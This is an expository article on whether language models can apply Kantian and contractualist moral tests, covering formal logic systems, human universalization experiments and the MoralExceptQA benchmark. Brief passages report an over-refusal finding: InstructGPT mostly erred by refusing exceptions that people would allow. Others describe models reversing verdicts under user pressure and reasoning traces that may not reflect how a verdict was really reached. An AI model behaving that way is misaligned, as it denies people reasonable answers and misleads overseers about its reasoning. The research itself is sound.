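# Can language models reliably apply Kantian and contractualist moral tests?

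## The two moral tests and what reliable use of them means

Kantian ethics and contractualism are moral theories that judge an act by the principle behind it. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that a person may act on a principle only if she could also will that everyone act on it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who set out contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each theory gives people a procedure to follow when they are unsure what to do, and researchers now check whether language models can follow these procedures too.

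A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, including much moral philosophy. A model can therefore often write a correct paragraph about Kant without applying Kant's test to anything, which causes much of the difficulty in designing experiments.

After that first stage, developers usually adjust the model by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward (Gabriel, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). For a language model, the reward may come from people's ratings of its answers or from an automatic check, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely.

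Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some companies show users only a summary of this trace. A trace on a moral question can look just like a person's reasoning, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is related to the model's verdict.

### Consequentialism and deontology

Philosophers usually contrast Kant's and Scanlon's views with consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by how good their outcomes are. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, different consequentialists want to spread happiness, create freedom or keep the human species alive, but all of them hold that only consequences matter. Act utilitarianism, the best-known of these views, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into separate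 claims, including the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends on a total to which everyone's pleasures and pains contribute.

Deontological views hold that morality requires or forbids some acts regardless of the total outcome. A deontologist may hold that breaking a promise is wrong even if breaking it would leave people slightly happier overall. Kant is the standard example of a deontologist. Contractualism also supports such prohibitions, though Scanlon derives them from the objections that individuals could raise.

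### The universal-law test

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a man who needs to borrow money. The man knows that he will not be able to repay it and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date. May he make the promise anyway?

He begins by stating his maxim, the principle behind his action, which specifies what he will do, in which circumstances and for what purpose. Here it is something like "when I need money, I will promise to repay a loan that I know I cannot repay, to get the money." The maxim must include the purpose because Kant's formula tests whether a reason is good enough. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, discusses another philosopher's example, the maxim of killing any baby of one's own that weighs less than six pounds at birth, and objects that this is not a proper maxim because it leaves out the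 mother's reason.

The man then imagines his maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in need of money always makes false promises to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* reconstructs the test so that people in this world also know about the law. Next he looks for a contradiction in conception, meaning that he cannot even conceive of acting on his maxim in such a world. He finds one, because lenders would laugh at a needy man's promise and lending on a promise could not survive. He would have to imagine getting money by promising in a world where nobody can. The maxim therefore fails, and he has what Kant calls a perfect duty not to act on it, which allows no exceptions for convenience.

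A maxim that passes this check is then tested for a contradiction in the will. Another of Kant's examples, the maxim of never helping anyone, illustrates this second test. A world in which nobody helps anybody is easy to conceive, so the maxim passes the first check. But a person who adopts it wants her own projects to succeed and will at some time need help with them, and a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means to it. If she willed that everyone adopt the maxim, she would be willing both that help exist and that it not exist. The resulting duty is imperfect, meaning that she must help others sometimes and to some extent but has some choice about when.

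Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Korsgaard considers a logical reading, on which the act becomes impossible once everyone attempts it, and a practical reading, which she prefers, on which the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. She also considers a third reading based on natural purposes. The lying promise involves a contradiction on both the logical and practical readings. The logical reading has trouble with a parent who kills children that cry at night in order to get more sleep. Enough false promises would destroy the practice of promising, but no amount of killing makes killing impossible, so on the logical reading this clearly wrong maxim involves no contradiction. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant’s Formula of Universal Law*, rejects the usual framing and holds that the agent must be able to will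 the maxim and the universal law at the same time. Anyone who grades a model on "the Kantian answer" therefore has to decide which version they mean, although the choice makes least difference for the lying promise, the standard textbook example.

### Universalization

Kant's test resembles the everyday argument "What if everybody did that?" Ewing explains the difference in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?* Kant looked for an inconsistency and tried to avoid arguing from consequences, whereas the everyday argument is that the results would be bad. One of Ewing's examples is a man who reasons that he need not pay his income tax because he would miss the money and the state would not. Nothing in this is inconceivable, but it goes wrong because nearly everyone could use the same excuse, and if they did, the state would have no revenue.

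Psychologists call this way of judging universalization. Taken literally, it would absurdly make it wrong to become a dentist, since things would go badly if everyone became one. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) therefore have people imagine that everyone *felt free* to do the same. Becoming a dentist passes this test because everyone already feels free to do it and few want to.

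In this form, universalization means predicting what would happen if everyone were permitted to do the act, which brings it close to rule consequentialism. According to *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the idea behind that theory is that the best moral theory is the one that would have the best consequences if people accepted it. John Stuart Mill believed that Kant's test amounted to much the same thing, because in his view Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting an immoral rule. Korsgaard replies that Mill's reading leaves Kant's word "contradiction" without a meaning. She adds that defining a rational person as someone who opposes bad consequences would restore a meaning, but it would also assume the link between rationality and morality that Kant was trying to prove.

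The tests can also give different verdicts. Suppose the man in need of money is the only person in the country with any inclination to make a lying promise, and his lender is too rich to notice the loss. Universalization permits the lie, because almost nothing would change if everyone felt free to do as he does. Kant's test forbids it, however honest his actual neighbours are, because the test concerns a world in which anyone in his position would lie, and in that world his promise would be worthless.

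A different confusion comes from universalizing the act instead of the maxim. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives the example of driving through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning. If everyone did it, there would be a traffic jam. But if everyone accepted convenience or habit as a good enough reason for doing it, there would be no problem, because few people have that habit.

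The result also depends on how broadly one describes the act. Kant concluded that one may not lie even to a would-be murderer about where his victim is. Ewing answers that this conclusion depends on taking all lies as the relevant class. General lying would destroy trust, but general lying to murderers to save the people they are looking for might do no harm, and Ewing sees no contradiction in it either.

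Many of the language-model experiments described as Kantian measure universalization. The researchers instruct a model to imagine everyone acting in the same way and to judge the act by what would result. A model that does this well has shown that it can forecast a collective outcome, but it need not have stated a maxim or looked for a contradiction in one.

### Scanlon's test: reasonable rejection

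*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) reproduces a famous contractualist example from Scanlon's 1998 book. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match will not end for another hour, and Jones's injury will get no worse if he waits. The question is whether he should wait until the match is over.

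A utilitarian has to count the audience. Suppose fifteen minutes of football gives each viewer one unit of happiness and Jones's extra pain takes away a million. Then his colleagues should free him if 900,000 people are watching and leave him there if 1,100,000 are. These numbers are arbitrary, but with any others, some audience would still be large enough to justify leaving him there.

Scanlon's test compares the objections that individuals could raise to the principles they would live under. Jones can object to a principle that permits the station to stay on the air while someone inside is in agony, because it would leave him in severe pain for up to an hour. Each viewer can object to a principle that requires the station to free Jones at once, because that viewer would miss a quarter of an hour of a football match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that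 objections are compared person by person, and that people may object only on their own behalf. No viewer suffers the combined disappointment of a million viewers, so nobody can raise that total as an objection. Jones therefore has the strongest objection, however many people are watching.

The example does not perfectly isolate the question of whether to add up harms and benefits across people. A reader named Ben commented under Bertram's post that Jones is suffering a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, so a person could side with Jones for that reason without having a view on that question.

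The lying promise is also wrong under this test, but for a different reason. People have strong reasons to want to be able to give assurances and to rely on them, and anyone who finds it a burden to keep a promise could have avoided the burden by not promising. Others could therefore reasonably reject a principle that allowed people to break their word whenever it suited them. Scanlon accepts Kant's observation that lying promises would stop working if they were generally permissible, but he thinks their wrongness depends on whether somebody has sufficient reason to reject the principle, given such effects, rather than on the contradiction itself. He admits that such judgments are messier than a check for consistency.

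They are also judgments about life under a principle, which is easy to miss when considering a single case. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the case of Grey, who could give White an organ, losing a few years of life so that White would gain many more. If one compares only those two burdens, White seems able to reject any principle that lets Grey refuse. Scanlon replies that under the principle White wants, nobody could count on keeping any organ, including White, who would have to give up the new one as soon as someone else could benefit more from it. This greatly weakens White's objection, and Scanlon thinks it is no longer enough to reject a principle that lets Grey refuse, though he allows that others may disagree.

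Comparing complaints person by person has a well-known difficulty with numbers. Five swimmers are stuck on one rock and one swimmer on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint about drowning, so comparing them one to one ends in a tie, and the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. Most people think she should save the five. Scanlon now agrees that it was a mistake to rule out adding complaints together altogether. In his revised account, equal reasons cancel out, so the single swimmer's reason cancels that of one of the five, and the reasons of the other four remain.

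This threatens to make the football audience's interests count again, so Scanlon has had to change his explanation of the transmitter room. He now argues that the viewers' reasons are not relevant to the decision. The station has led people to expect an uninterrupted match, but Jones's pain is enough to release it from that obligation, which leaves no viewers' claims to add up. The same viewers do count when the station chooses an hour for routine maintenance. Jones is still rescued, but the theory is harder to apply because one must first decide which reasons are relevant, and Scanlon concedes that this is, broadly speaking, a moral question. The choice of account also affects grading, since a model that favours the larger of two groups with equal claims is wrong under strict person-by-person comparison but right under the 2025 account.

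### Gauthier's contractarianism

Contractarianism is a different theory from contractualism, despite the similar name. Scanlon somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the word suggests an agreement and he thinks that morality rests on reasons. In David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), morality consists of rules that self-interested rational agents would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the agents as bargaining over the gains from cooperation. Each compares what she gives up, relative to her ideal outcome, with what the others give up. The reasonable bargain is the one that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

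In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain and restated the rule in terms of gains. A person's proportionate gain is

(what she gets − her minimum) ÷ (her maximum − her minimum),

where the minimum is her payoff with none of the benefits of cooperation and the maximum is her payoff with all the benefits she could possibly have. The parties choose the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. Suppose that Ann could gain anything from 0 to 10 by working with Bo, that Bo could gain anything from 0 to 100, and that only two arrangements are open to them. One gives Ann 5 and Bo 50, which is half of the possible gain for each. The other gives Ann 2 and Bo 90, or a fifth and nine tenths. Gauthier's rule selects the arrangement with equal halves, although the total is much smaller.

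Scanlon requires each person to consider everyone else's reasons when deciding what she can reasonably reject, whereas for Gauthier another person's reasons matter to her only if she happens to care about him or if his likely actions affect her. A contractarian could still require a rescue in the transmitter room, perhaps because stations need technicians and technicians would not work without such a rule. But Jones's protection would then depend on his usefulness. Critics object that people who have little to contribute, including some severely disabled people, may end up with no protection.

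### Four questions about reliability

Reinforcement learning and act utilitarianism both involve maximizing a quantity. Gabriel argued in 2020 that consequentialism would probably be easier to build into machines trained by optimization, while Kantian and contractualist tests need an agent that understands what a reason is. This is a weaker claim than saying that such machines suit only consequentialist ethics.

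Evidence on this has to come from what models do with the tests, and "can models use them reliably?" covers four questions.

A model is competent at these tests if it can carry out their steps on a new case. For the Kantian test, it must state a maxim with its purpose, imagine the maxim as a law and find any contradiction. For the contractualist test, it must work out who would live under a principle and compare their objections. Because philosophers disagree about the tests, competence has to mean following a stated version correctly. A correct verdict is weak evidence of competence, since nearly every moral theory condemns the lying promise. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, give the example of two models that reach the same verdict by different reasoning. Both approve of a doctor's breaking confidentiality to prevent harm,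 but one weighs consequences throughout, while the other goes from duty to character to costs and benefits.

A model is consistent if it treats cases alike when they are alike in every morally relevant respect. If it condemns the borrower, it should also condemn a tenant who gets a flat by promising rent that she knows she cannot pay. A model can judge one case competently without being consistent, and a program that answers "impermissible" to everything is consistent without being competent. A model can also be consistent or inconsistent in its method. Huang and colleagues had three models reason in four steps and used another model to divide 100 points at each step among five moral theories. The leading theory changed in 55 to 58 percent of the moves from one step to the next, and a single theory led throughout in only 16 to 18 percent of answers. These figures are less alarming than they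 sound, because the leading theory typically had only about 35 points, so a small shift could change the leader, and nobody had told the models to keep to one theory. It would be a failure if a user had asked for Scanlon's test and the model had switched to adding up benefits halfway through.

A model resists irrelevant pressure if it keeps its verdict when faced with something that has no moral bearing, such as a user insisting that it is wrong or adding a distracting detail. A model could treat a hundred plainly worded cases alike and still give way as soon as someone argues with it. Consistency and resistance to pressure are related, since Huang and colleagues found that persuasion worked 1.29 times as often on answers that varied a great deal between theories, but with a ratio of that size, persuasion could still overturn many steady answers. A model should also change its verdict when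 it learns a morally relevant fact. If it turns out that the lender means the money as a gift and both men know that the promise is a joke, the verdict on the borrower ought to change.

The remaining question is faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer. A model may call a lying promise wrong only because its training text repeatedly condemns such promises, even when its reasoning trace contains a flawless derivation of that verdict. Reading the trace more carefully will not reveal this, so an experimenter has to intervene, for example by altering a step of the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes. A model can also be faithful and still fail in every other respect. It could misapply Kant's test, reverse its verdict when the user complained, and accurately report having done both.

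## Formal systems that carry out the tests explicitly

A person who applies Kant's test to the lying promise relies on many facts without noticing, such as that lenders learn from experience, but a computer that applies the test by formal logic can use only what somebody has written down for it. Although the systems in this section are not language models, they show what a language model would have to supply for itself to be competent.

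### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, extends ordinary logic with the notions that the universal-law test uses. The result is the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. It deals with three types of thing (objects, agents and actions) and has four main expressions:

- Does(a, b) means that agent a performs action b.
- Causes(x, y) means that doing or omitting x brings about y.
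- Wills(a, y) means that agent a is committed to bringing about y.
- For(x, y) means doing or omitting x for the purpose y. This is how FULL represents a maxim.

A few rules connect these expressions. Nobody can will both a thing and its opposite. Anyone who wills a thing also wills whatever follows from it. An agent must be alive to will anything. Someone who acts for a purpose performs the act and wills the purpose, and a rational agent also takes the act to be a cause of the purpose.

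To turn a maxim M into a universal law, written UL(M), one replaces the names in it with variables, so that everyone who has the purpose performs the action. The test is then:

M is permissible for agent a if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with Wills(a, UL(M)) and Wills(a, M).

Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and is thinking of falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan. Her maxim is

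For(Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli)),

and the universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Olson adds three background facts. Someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money. A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it. And people believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones. The proof goes as follows:

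1. Karli wills the universal law. Since someone else wants travel money, she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. She therefore wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
3. She therefore wills that her own false promise to Jan does not cause her to have the money.
4. She also wills her maxim, so she wills that her false promise does cause her to have the money.
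5. Nobody can will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Every step follows, but the third background fact is too strong, because it implies that one false promise anywhere destroys everybody's trust. Karli's maxim already includes a false promise, so the contradiction arises even without the universal law in the proof. In reality, a lone liar often gets her money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add expressions for "few" and "most". If lenders stopped believing promises only when most needy borrowers lied, Karli's lie alone would not destroy trust, and the proof would need the universal law again.

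Olson's other two proofs do not have this problem. In one, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. She can hold the job only if nobody murders her, but under the universal law another candidate would. In the other, she never helps anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everybody wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But everyone needs help at some point to stay alive, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive, and she has to be alive to will anything. Because this contradiction concerns a condition of willing anything, Olson classifies it as a contradiction in the will, which gives rise to an imperfect duty.

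However, the resulting duty is strange. FULL defines an obligation as a ban on the opposite behaviour for the same purpose, so Olson's result, read literally, is that Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure time.

### Hooker and Kim's action plans

Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) had already used modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, for a test of this kind. They treat the programmer, rather than the machine, as the agent whose reasons are tested. They argue that because people act for reasons, one can write any action as a conditional "action plan", such as "If I would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal one."

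Their generalization principle requires that the agent can rationally believe that her reasons would still apply, and that she could still act on them, if everyone with the same reasons did the same. In symbols, with C for the reasons, A for the action and a for the agent:

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it. The shopper's plan fails because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, shops would lock up their watches, and she could no longer get away with it.

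FULL and this account reach similar verdicts in different ways. In FULL, the contradiction comes from explicit rules about willing and causing. Hooker and Kim have no operator for causes, and the verdict depends on what a rational person could believe about shops. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) explicitly separate ethical theory from observation. Ethical theory produces a "test proposition", like the formula above with the watch theft filled in, and researchers use observation to decide whether it is true, for example by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. The paper uses logical notation for precision but deliberately defines no deductive system, so a computer has no proof to search for.

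McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that the principle catches only contradictions in conception, so a plan never to help anyone passes. FULL can condemn this plan because it adds a rule about what willing requires. McDonald also doubted that machines could even attempt to judge what it is rational to believe or what an agent takes as a reason. Language models now make these judgments on request, but how well they make them is still an open question.

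### Contractualism as a contest between arguments

Scanlon's test compares people's objections, so it needs a different kind of formal system. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) builds the test on ASPIC+, an existing system for formal argument. An argument in ASPIC+ is a chain of rules leading from premises to a conclusion. One argument can attack another by contradicting one of its premises or its conclusion, or by showing that one of its rules does not apply in the case being considered.

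Scanlon places three limits on the reasons people may use to reject a principle. The reasons must be personal, meaning that they concern effects on people and not, say, the value of a landscape in itself. They must be individual, so nobody may appeal to a total across people. And they must be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position would have them. The framework therefore defines a moral reason as a link between one fact, one person and one value, such as privacy, that anybody could invoke. Each reason has a number for how strongly that person takes the fact to promote or violate the value, and the framework discards reasons below a set threshold. Undisputed facts about the situation then determine who may raise which reason. For example, if an action physically injures one person, another person cannot object to the injury as though it were her own.

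In the worked example, a household assistant knows that Alma has secretly smoked a cigarette. Her partner, Bruno, is talking to the assistant, which must decide whether to tell him.

Alma's privacy reason has a weight of 3. Bruno's autonomy reason has a weight of 2, because the information would let him make better-informed choices. The threshold is 2, so both count. Alma has a privacy concern because the information is hers and she is not the one receiving it. She also considers it sensitive, so she argues that the assistant should not tell Bruno. Bruno argues that the assistant should tell him because he would receive the information and having it matters to his autonomy. The conclusions conflict, so each argument attacks the other, and an attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker. Alma's argument therefore defeats Bruno's, and the assistant keeps quiet. If Alma had consented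 to disclosure, a further rule would have blocked the step from her privacy concern to silence, and the assistant would have told Bruno.

The framework never adds weights, so ten housemates, each with an autonomy reason of weight 2, would still lose to Alma. This reproduces Scanlon's treatment of the football audience, but also the difficulty about numbers. If each of the six stranded swimmers has a complaint of equal weight, the arguments for the two rocks defeat one another and the framework gives no verdict. It would need another rule to represent Scanlon's revised account.

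Unlike Scanlon, who tests principles, the framework evaluates a single act. One could say that a principle permitting disclosure fails here because Alma's objection to it is stronger than Bruno's objection to a principle forbidding it. But Scanlon would also want to know what it is like to live under each principle, including for people who would stop talking freely at home if their devices might repeat what they said. The example includes no argument on behalf of those people because nobody entered one.

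The weights are a larger problem. They record how strongly each person feels about a value, whereas Scanlon's generic reasons depend on a person's position, not on individual preferences. If Bruno declared a weight of 4, the assistant would have to tell him. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their weights in this way, and that the link between a weight and a reasonable objection is still informal. The list of values is also fixed in advance, so an objection based on a value outside the list can never arise.

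### Describing the maxim

A Kantian system has no such weights, but it has to start from a description of the act, and that description can determine the verdict. Olson gives the example of Karli murdering Jan. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is also a true description of this act, and under that description the act might be permissible.

A description can also be too narrow. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote an earlier version of the universal-law test for Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs. A maxim there consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal. Singh notes that a maxim of lying for easy money whenever one's name is John Doe passes, because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. FULL avoids this problem by leaving circumstances out of the maxim, but circumstances often matter. Critics of Kant have worried that the test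 would reject a man's maxim of marrying another man in order to spend his life with him, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Kantians reply that the relevant circumstance is that he loves the other man, not that he is male, and this maxim passes. Singh observes that seeing why the second description is better requires some knowledge of marriage.

Hooker and Kim offer a partial remedy by requiring the most general description of a plan that is still true to the agent's reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss, is stuck in heavy traffic and can get away with it. His plan passes when described this narrowly, because such situations are too rare for anyone to crack down on the practice. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that it is important to be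 on time. A plan based on that reason fails, because the city would start to monitor its drivers. The requirement would also expose a John Doe who would lie under any name. Applying it takes knowledge of what the agent would do in other situations, though, and Hooker and Kim leave the job of finding the right plan to people.

Sanwoolu (2025) argues that a language model could do that job without being a moral agent. Some philosophers hold that deontological standards cannot apply to machines, because machines lack moral agency. Sanwoolu accepts that machines have no free will or sense of duty, but argues that they can still follow a principle, just as a child can learn to tell the truth before she understands why.

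The remaining objection, which Sanwoolu takes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, is that Kant's test gives no guidance on which facts belong in a maxim. For example, causing pain is wrong, but perhaps not if it is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong again if the person was unjustly convicted. Sanwoolu answers that people use practical judgment, the ability to see which rule a case falls under and to revise the rule in light of the case. Someone who promised Toby $5,000 under duress can replace "keep promises" with a maxim about promises made under duress, and then test the new maxim.

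Sanwoolu finds a functional equivalent of this ability in the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer weighs each word against the others around it, so it can distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". The example is good evidence that a model uses context, but it does not test the further ability to pick out the facts that matter morally.

Sanwoolu's other example is more relevant, but it supports the objection at least as well as the reply. She told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for his maxim. Gemini first suggested that Harry was willing to waste energy, and concluded that his maxim failed. Asked for alternatives, it suggested that Harry could not afford a better oven, which might pass or fail depending on the framing, and that he would use the oven just once while working towards something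 more sustainable, which would probably pass. Sanwoolu sees this as sensitivity to context, but she had told Gemini nothing about Harry's income or plans. Gemini invented several reasons for one act, with different verdicts, and the test provides no way to choose between them. She also notes that Gemini rejected some maxims because of bad consequences, where a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will.

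A more capable model would still lack Harry's reason for using the oven unless somebody supplied it. This difficulty shrinks if Harry states his reason or the model is evaluating its own plan, but the model would still have to determine which of the stated facts are morally relevant and whether the stated reason is the real one.

### What a proof can guarantee

Once somebody has fixed the description of a case and the background facts, a proof guarantees that the verdict follows from them. Two cases with the same formal description must get the same verdict, and a user cannot change the verdict by objecting to it. Formal checking can also reveal gaps in a theory. Singh found that the universal-law test becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", and had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the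 goal.

Prohibitions are better supported than permissions. FULL can prohibit an act with one derivation of a contradiction, which anyone can check, but an act is permitted only if no such derivation exists, and no general procedure can always confirm this in a logic as expressive as FULL. A permission may also result from missing knowledge. A system with no information about how lenders react to broken promises would allow Karli's. For example, Singh follows Korsgaard in describing the householder's lie to the murderer at the door as lying to a liar, since the murderer conceals his intentions, and Isabelle proves the lie permissible. But Singh's notes on the proof explain that the common-sense assumptions were too weak to generate a prohibition and that the proof does not use them.

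A proof checker would also have missed the overly strong premise in Karli's case, because her maxim really does contradict it. It would have helped to remove the universal law and see whether the contradiction remained, which shows whether the contradiction depends on universalization. Someone would still have to judge how much lying a practice of promising can survive. Similarly, a computer can't confirm that Alma's privacy deserves a 3, though it can confirm that 3 is greater than 2.

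A combined system could use a language model to describe the case and a formal system to draw the conclusion. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a language model selects which arguments to construct. The model would then handle only the steps that a proof cannot check.

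## Comparisons with human judgments about breaking rules

Researchers cannot prove that a language model has described a case fairly or weighed a privacy concern sensibly, so they often compare its verdicts with people's. They mostly use cases where someone has a reason to break a familiar rule. Interpreting these comparisons requires some idea of how people reach their own verdicts.

### How people universalize

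In 2020, Levine and colleagues expressed universalization as a formula. Suppose a new hook lets people catch far more fish. Let U(n) be the total benefit to everyone if n people use it, and let nᵢ be the number of "interested parties", the people who would use it if they felt free to. The probability that someone finds it acceptable for one person to use the hook is

P(acceptable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

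This compares a world where nobody uses the hook with a world where everyone who wants to use it does. The number τ sets how much the difference between them matters, and β is a general leaning towards disapproval, or towards approval if it is negative. For example, with τ = 2 and β = −1, the probability is 73 percent if the two worlds are equally good and 27 percent if the second is one unit worse.

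Levine and colleagues tested the formula on threshold problems, in which a few people can do something harmlessly but everyone suffers if many do it. In their main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. The fish are safe if fewer than three people use a new hook, and die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, nobody else is interested, while in the other, everyone would like to use the hook but holds back out of concern for the fish. John does no harm in either version, so anyone who looks only at actual consequences should judge them the same way. Across this and four similar stories, 76 percent of participants found the action acceptable in the first version and only 44 percent in the second.

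Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm, so in a further experiment the others held back because they were attached to traditional fishing and did not know that the fish were at risk. When widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish, 51 percent of participants approved of John using it, compared with 93 percent when it would not. The others behaved identically in both cases, so a norm cannot explain the difference.

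Another variation separates universalization from Kant's test. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil to increase his profits. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die, but John would still make his money, so on Korsgaard's practical reading there is no contradiction in conception. Approval fell from 71 percent when the others were not interested in using the oil to 42 percent when they were. Participants cared about how everyone on the lake would fare, not only about whether John's plan would defeat itself.

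Many people do not universalize. When participants judged the fishing story with six different numbers of interested parties, 55 percent always approved and 18 percent always disapproved. The remaining 27 percent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the number became large enough to harm the fish. The researchers had already excluded half of their 700 recruits for failing control questions, so these percentages come from careful readers.

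Children aged four to eleven showed a weaker version of the pattern. They heard about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection, and were more likely to approve if no other child wanted one. However, 79 percent of the children who heard both versions gave the same answer to both. Of the others, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction. Age made no clear difference, although the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that such reasoning usually requires philosophical training.

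### Jumping the queue

The fishing story includes the exact number of hooks the lake can bear. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied whether people can work out such consequences for themselves. Forty-nine people watched videos of eight game characters queueing for water, in which one character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. They rated how acceptable this was on 39 different maps.

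The researchers simulated what would happen if everyone felt free to leave the queue. At every step, each character took the shortest route to the water and treated the others as obstacles. On a map with a narrow path to a single well, the characters got in one another's way, while on an open map with plenty of water they did at least as well as in a queue. The simulation results correlated at 0.84 with the estimates of a separate group of people, where 1 is a perfect match.

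The researchers then predicted the moral ratings from the simulation and four measures of what the queue-jumper actually caused, such as total time saved and places lost by others. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.84 when the simulation was left out. Universalization improved the predictions, but actual outcomes already explained most of the variation. Its contribution is clearest on a map where participants condemned the queue-jumper even though he slightly improved overall welfare. The path would have been blocked if everyone had done the same.

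### Approximating an agreement

Imagining a queue in complete disorder takes effort, because each person plans around what everyone else might do. *How do People Universalize?* compares shortcuts people might use, from rules of thumb to more exhaustive planning. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues apply the idea of saving effort to morality as a whole. On their theory, the ideal solution to a conflict is whatever the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate. Since negotiating is usually too slow, people approximate the result. They can follow a rule that settles many cases at once, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to break it, or imagine the negotiation (virtual bargaining). They should put in more effort when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual.

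*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates virtual bargaining with the example of an employee who must submit a report by five o'clock on Friday but has spent all day helping her supervisor with an emergency. If the supervisor would clearly agree to a late report, she may submit it late without asking.

Levine, Chater and colleagues use "contractualism" broadly enough to include Gauthier's self-interested bargainers. Their usual model of an ideal agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. An equal split gives them $5 and $10, the amounts with the largest product. This kind of agreement, like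 Gauthier's bargain but unlike Scanlon's test, depends on what each party could get without a deal. The researchers acknowledge that many people believe those with no bargaining power still have basic rights.

The theory also has critics among psychologists. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes that computing capacity alone determines which kind of moral reasoning people use, and argues that their preferences for some kinds of judgment over others also influence it.

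### MoralExceptQA

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) turned research of this kind into MoralExceptQA, a test in which language models predict whether most people would permit an exception to a rule. Its 148 short cases cover three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at an invented summer camp. The researchers varied who gains, who loses and whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose. For example, 88 percent of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the queue at a deli, but only 5 percent would let someone skip an airport queue when their flight leaves in three hours.

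The researchers also designed a chain of questions based on contractualist psychology. The questions cover the purpose of the rule, whether this case would violate that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The model answers them one at a time, with access to its previous answers, then decides whether breaking the rule is OK. The researchers tried this on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

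The main score was F1, which counts success on both permissible and impermissible cases, so a model cannot do well by always giving the same answer. InstructGPT scored 53.9 out of 100 without the questions and 64.5 with them, while random guessing scored 49.4. Its accuracy rose much less, from 64.4 to 66.1 percent, and a program that always answered "no" would have reached 60.8 percent. The questions had a larger effect on the kind of mistake InstructGPT made. Refusals to allow an exception that people would allow fell from almost all of its errors to about two thirds.

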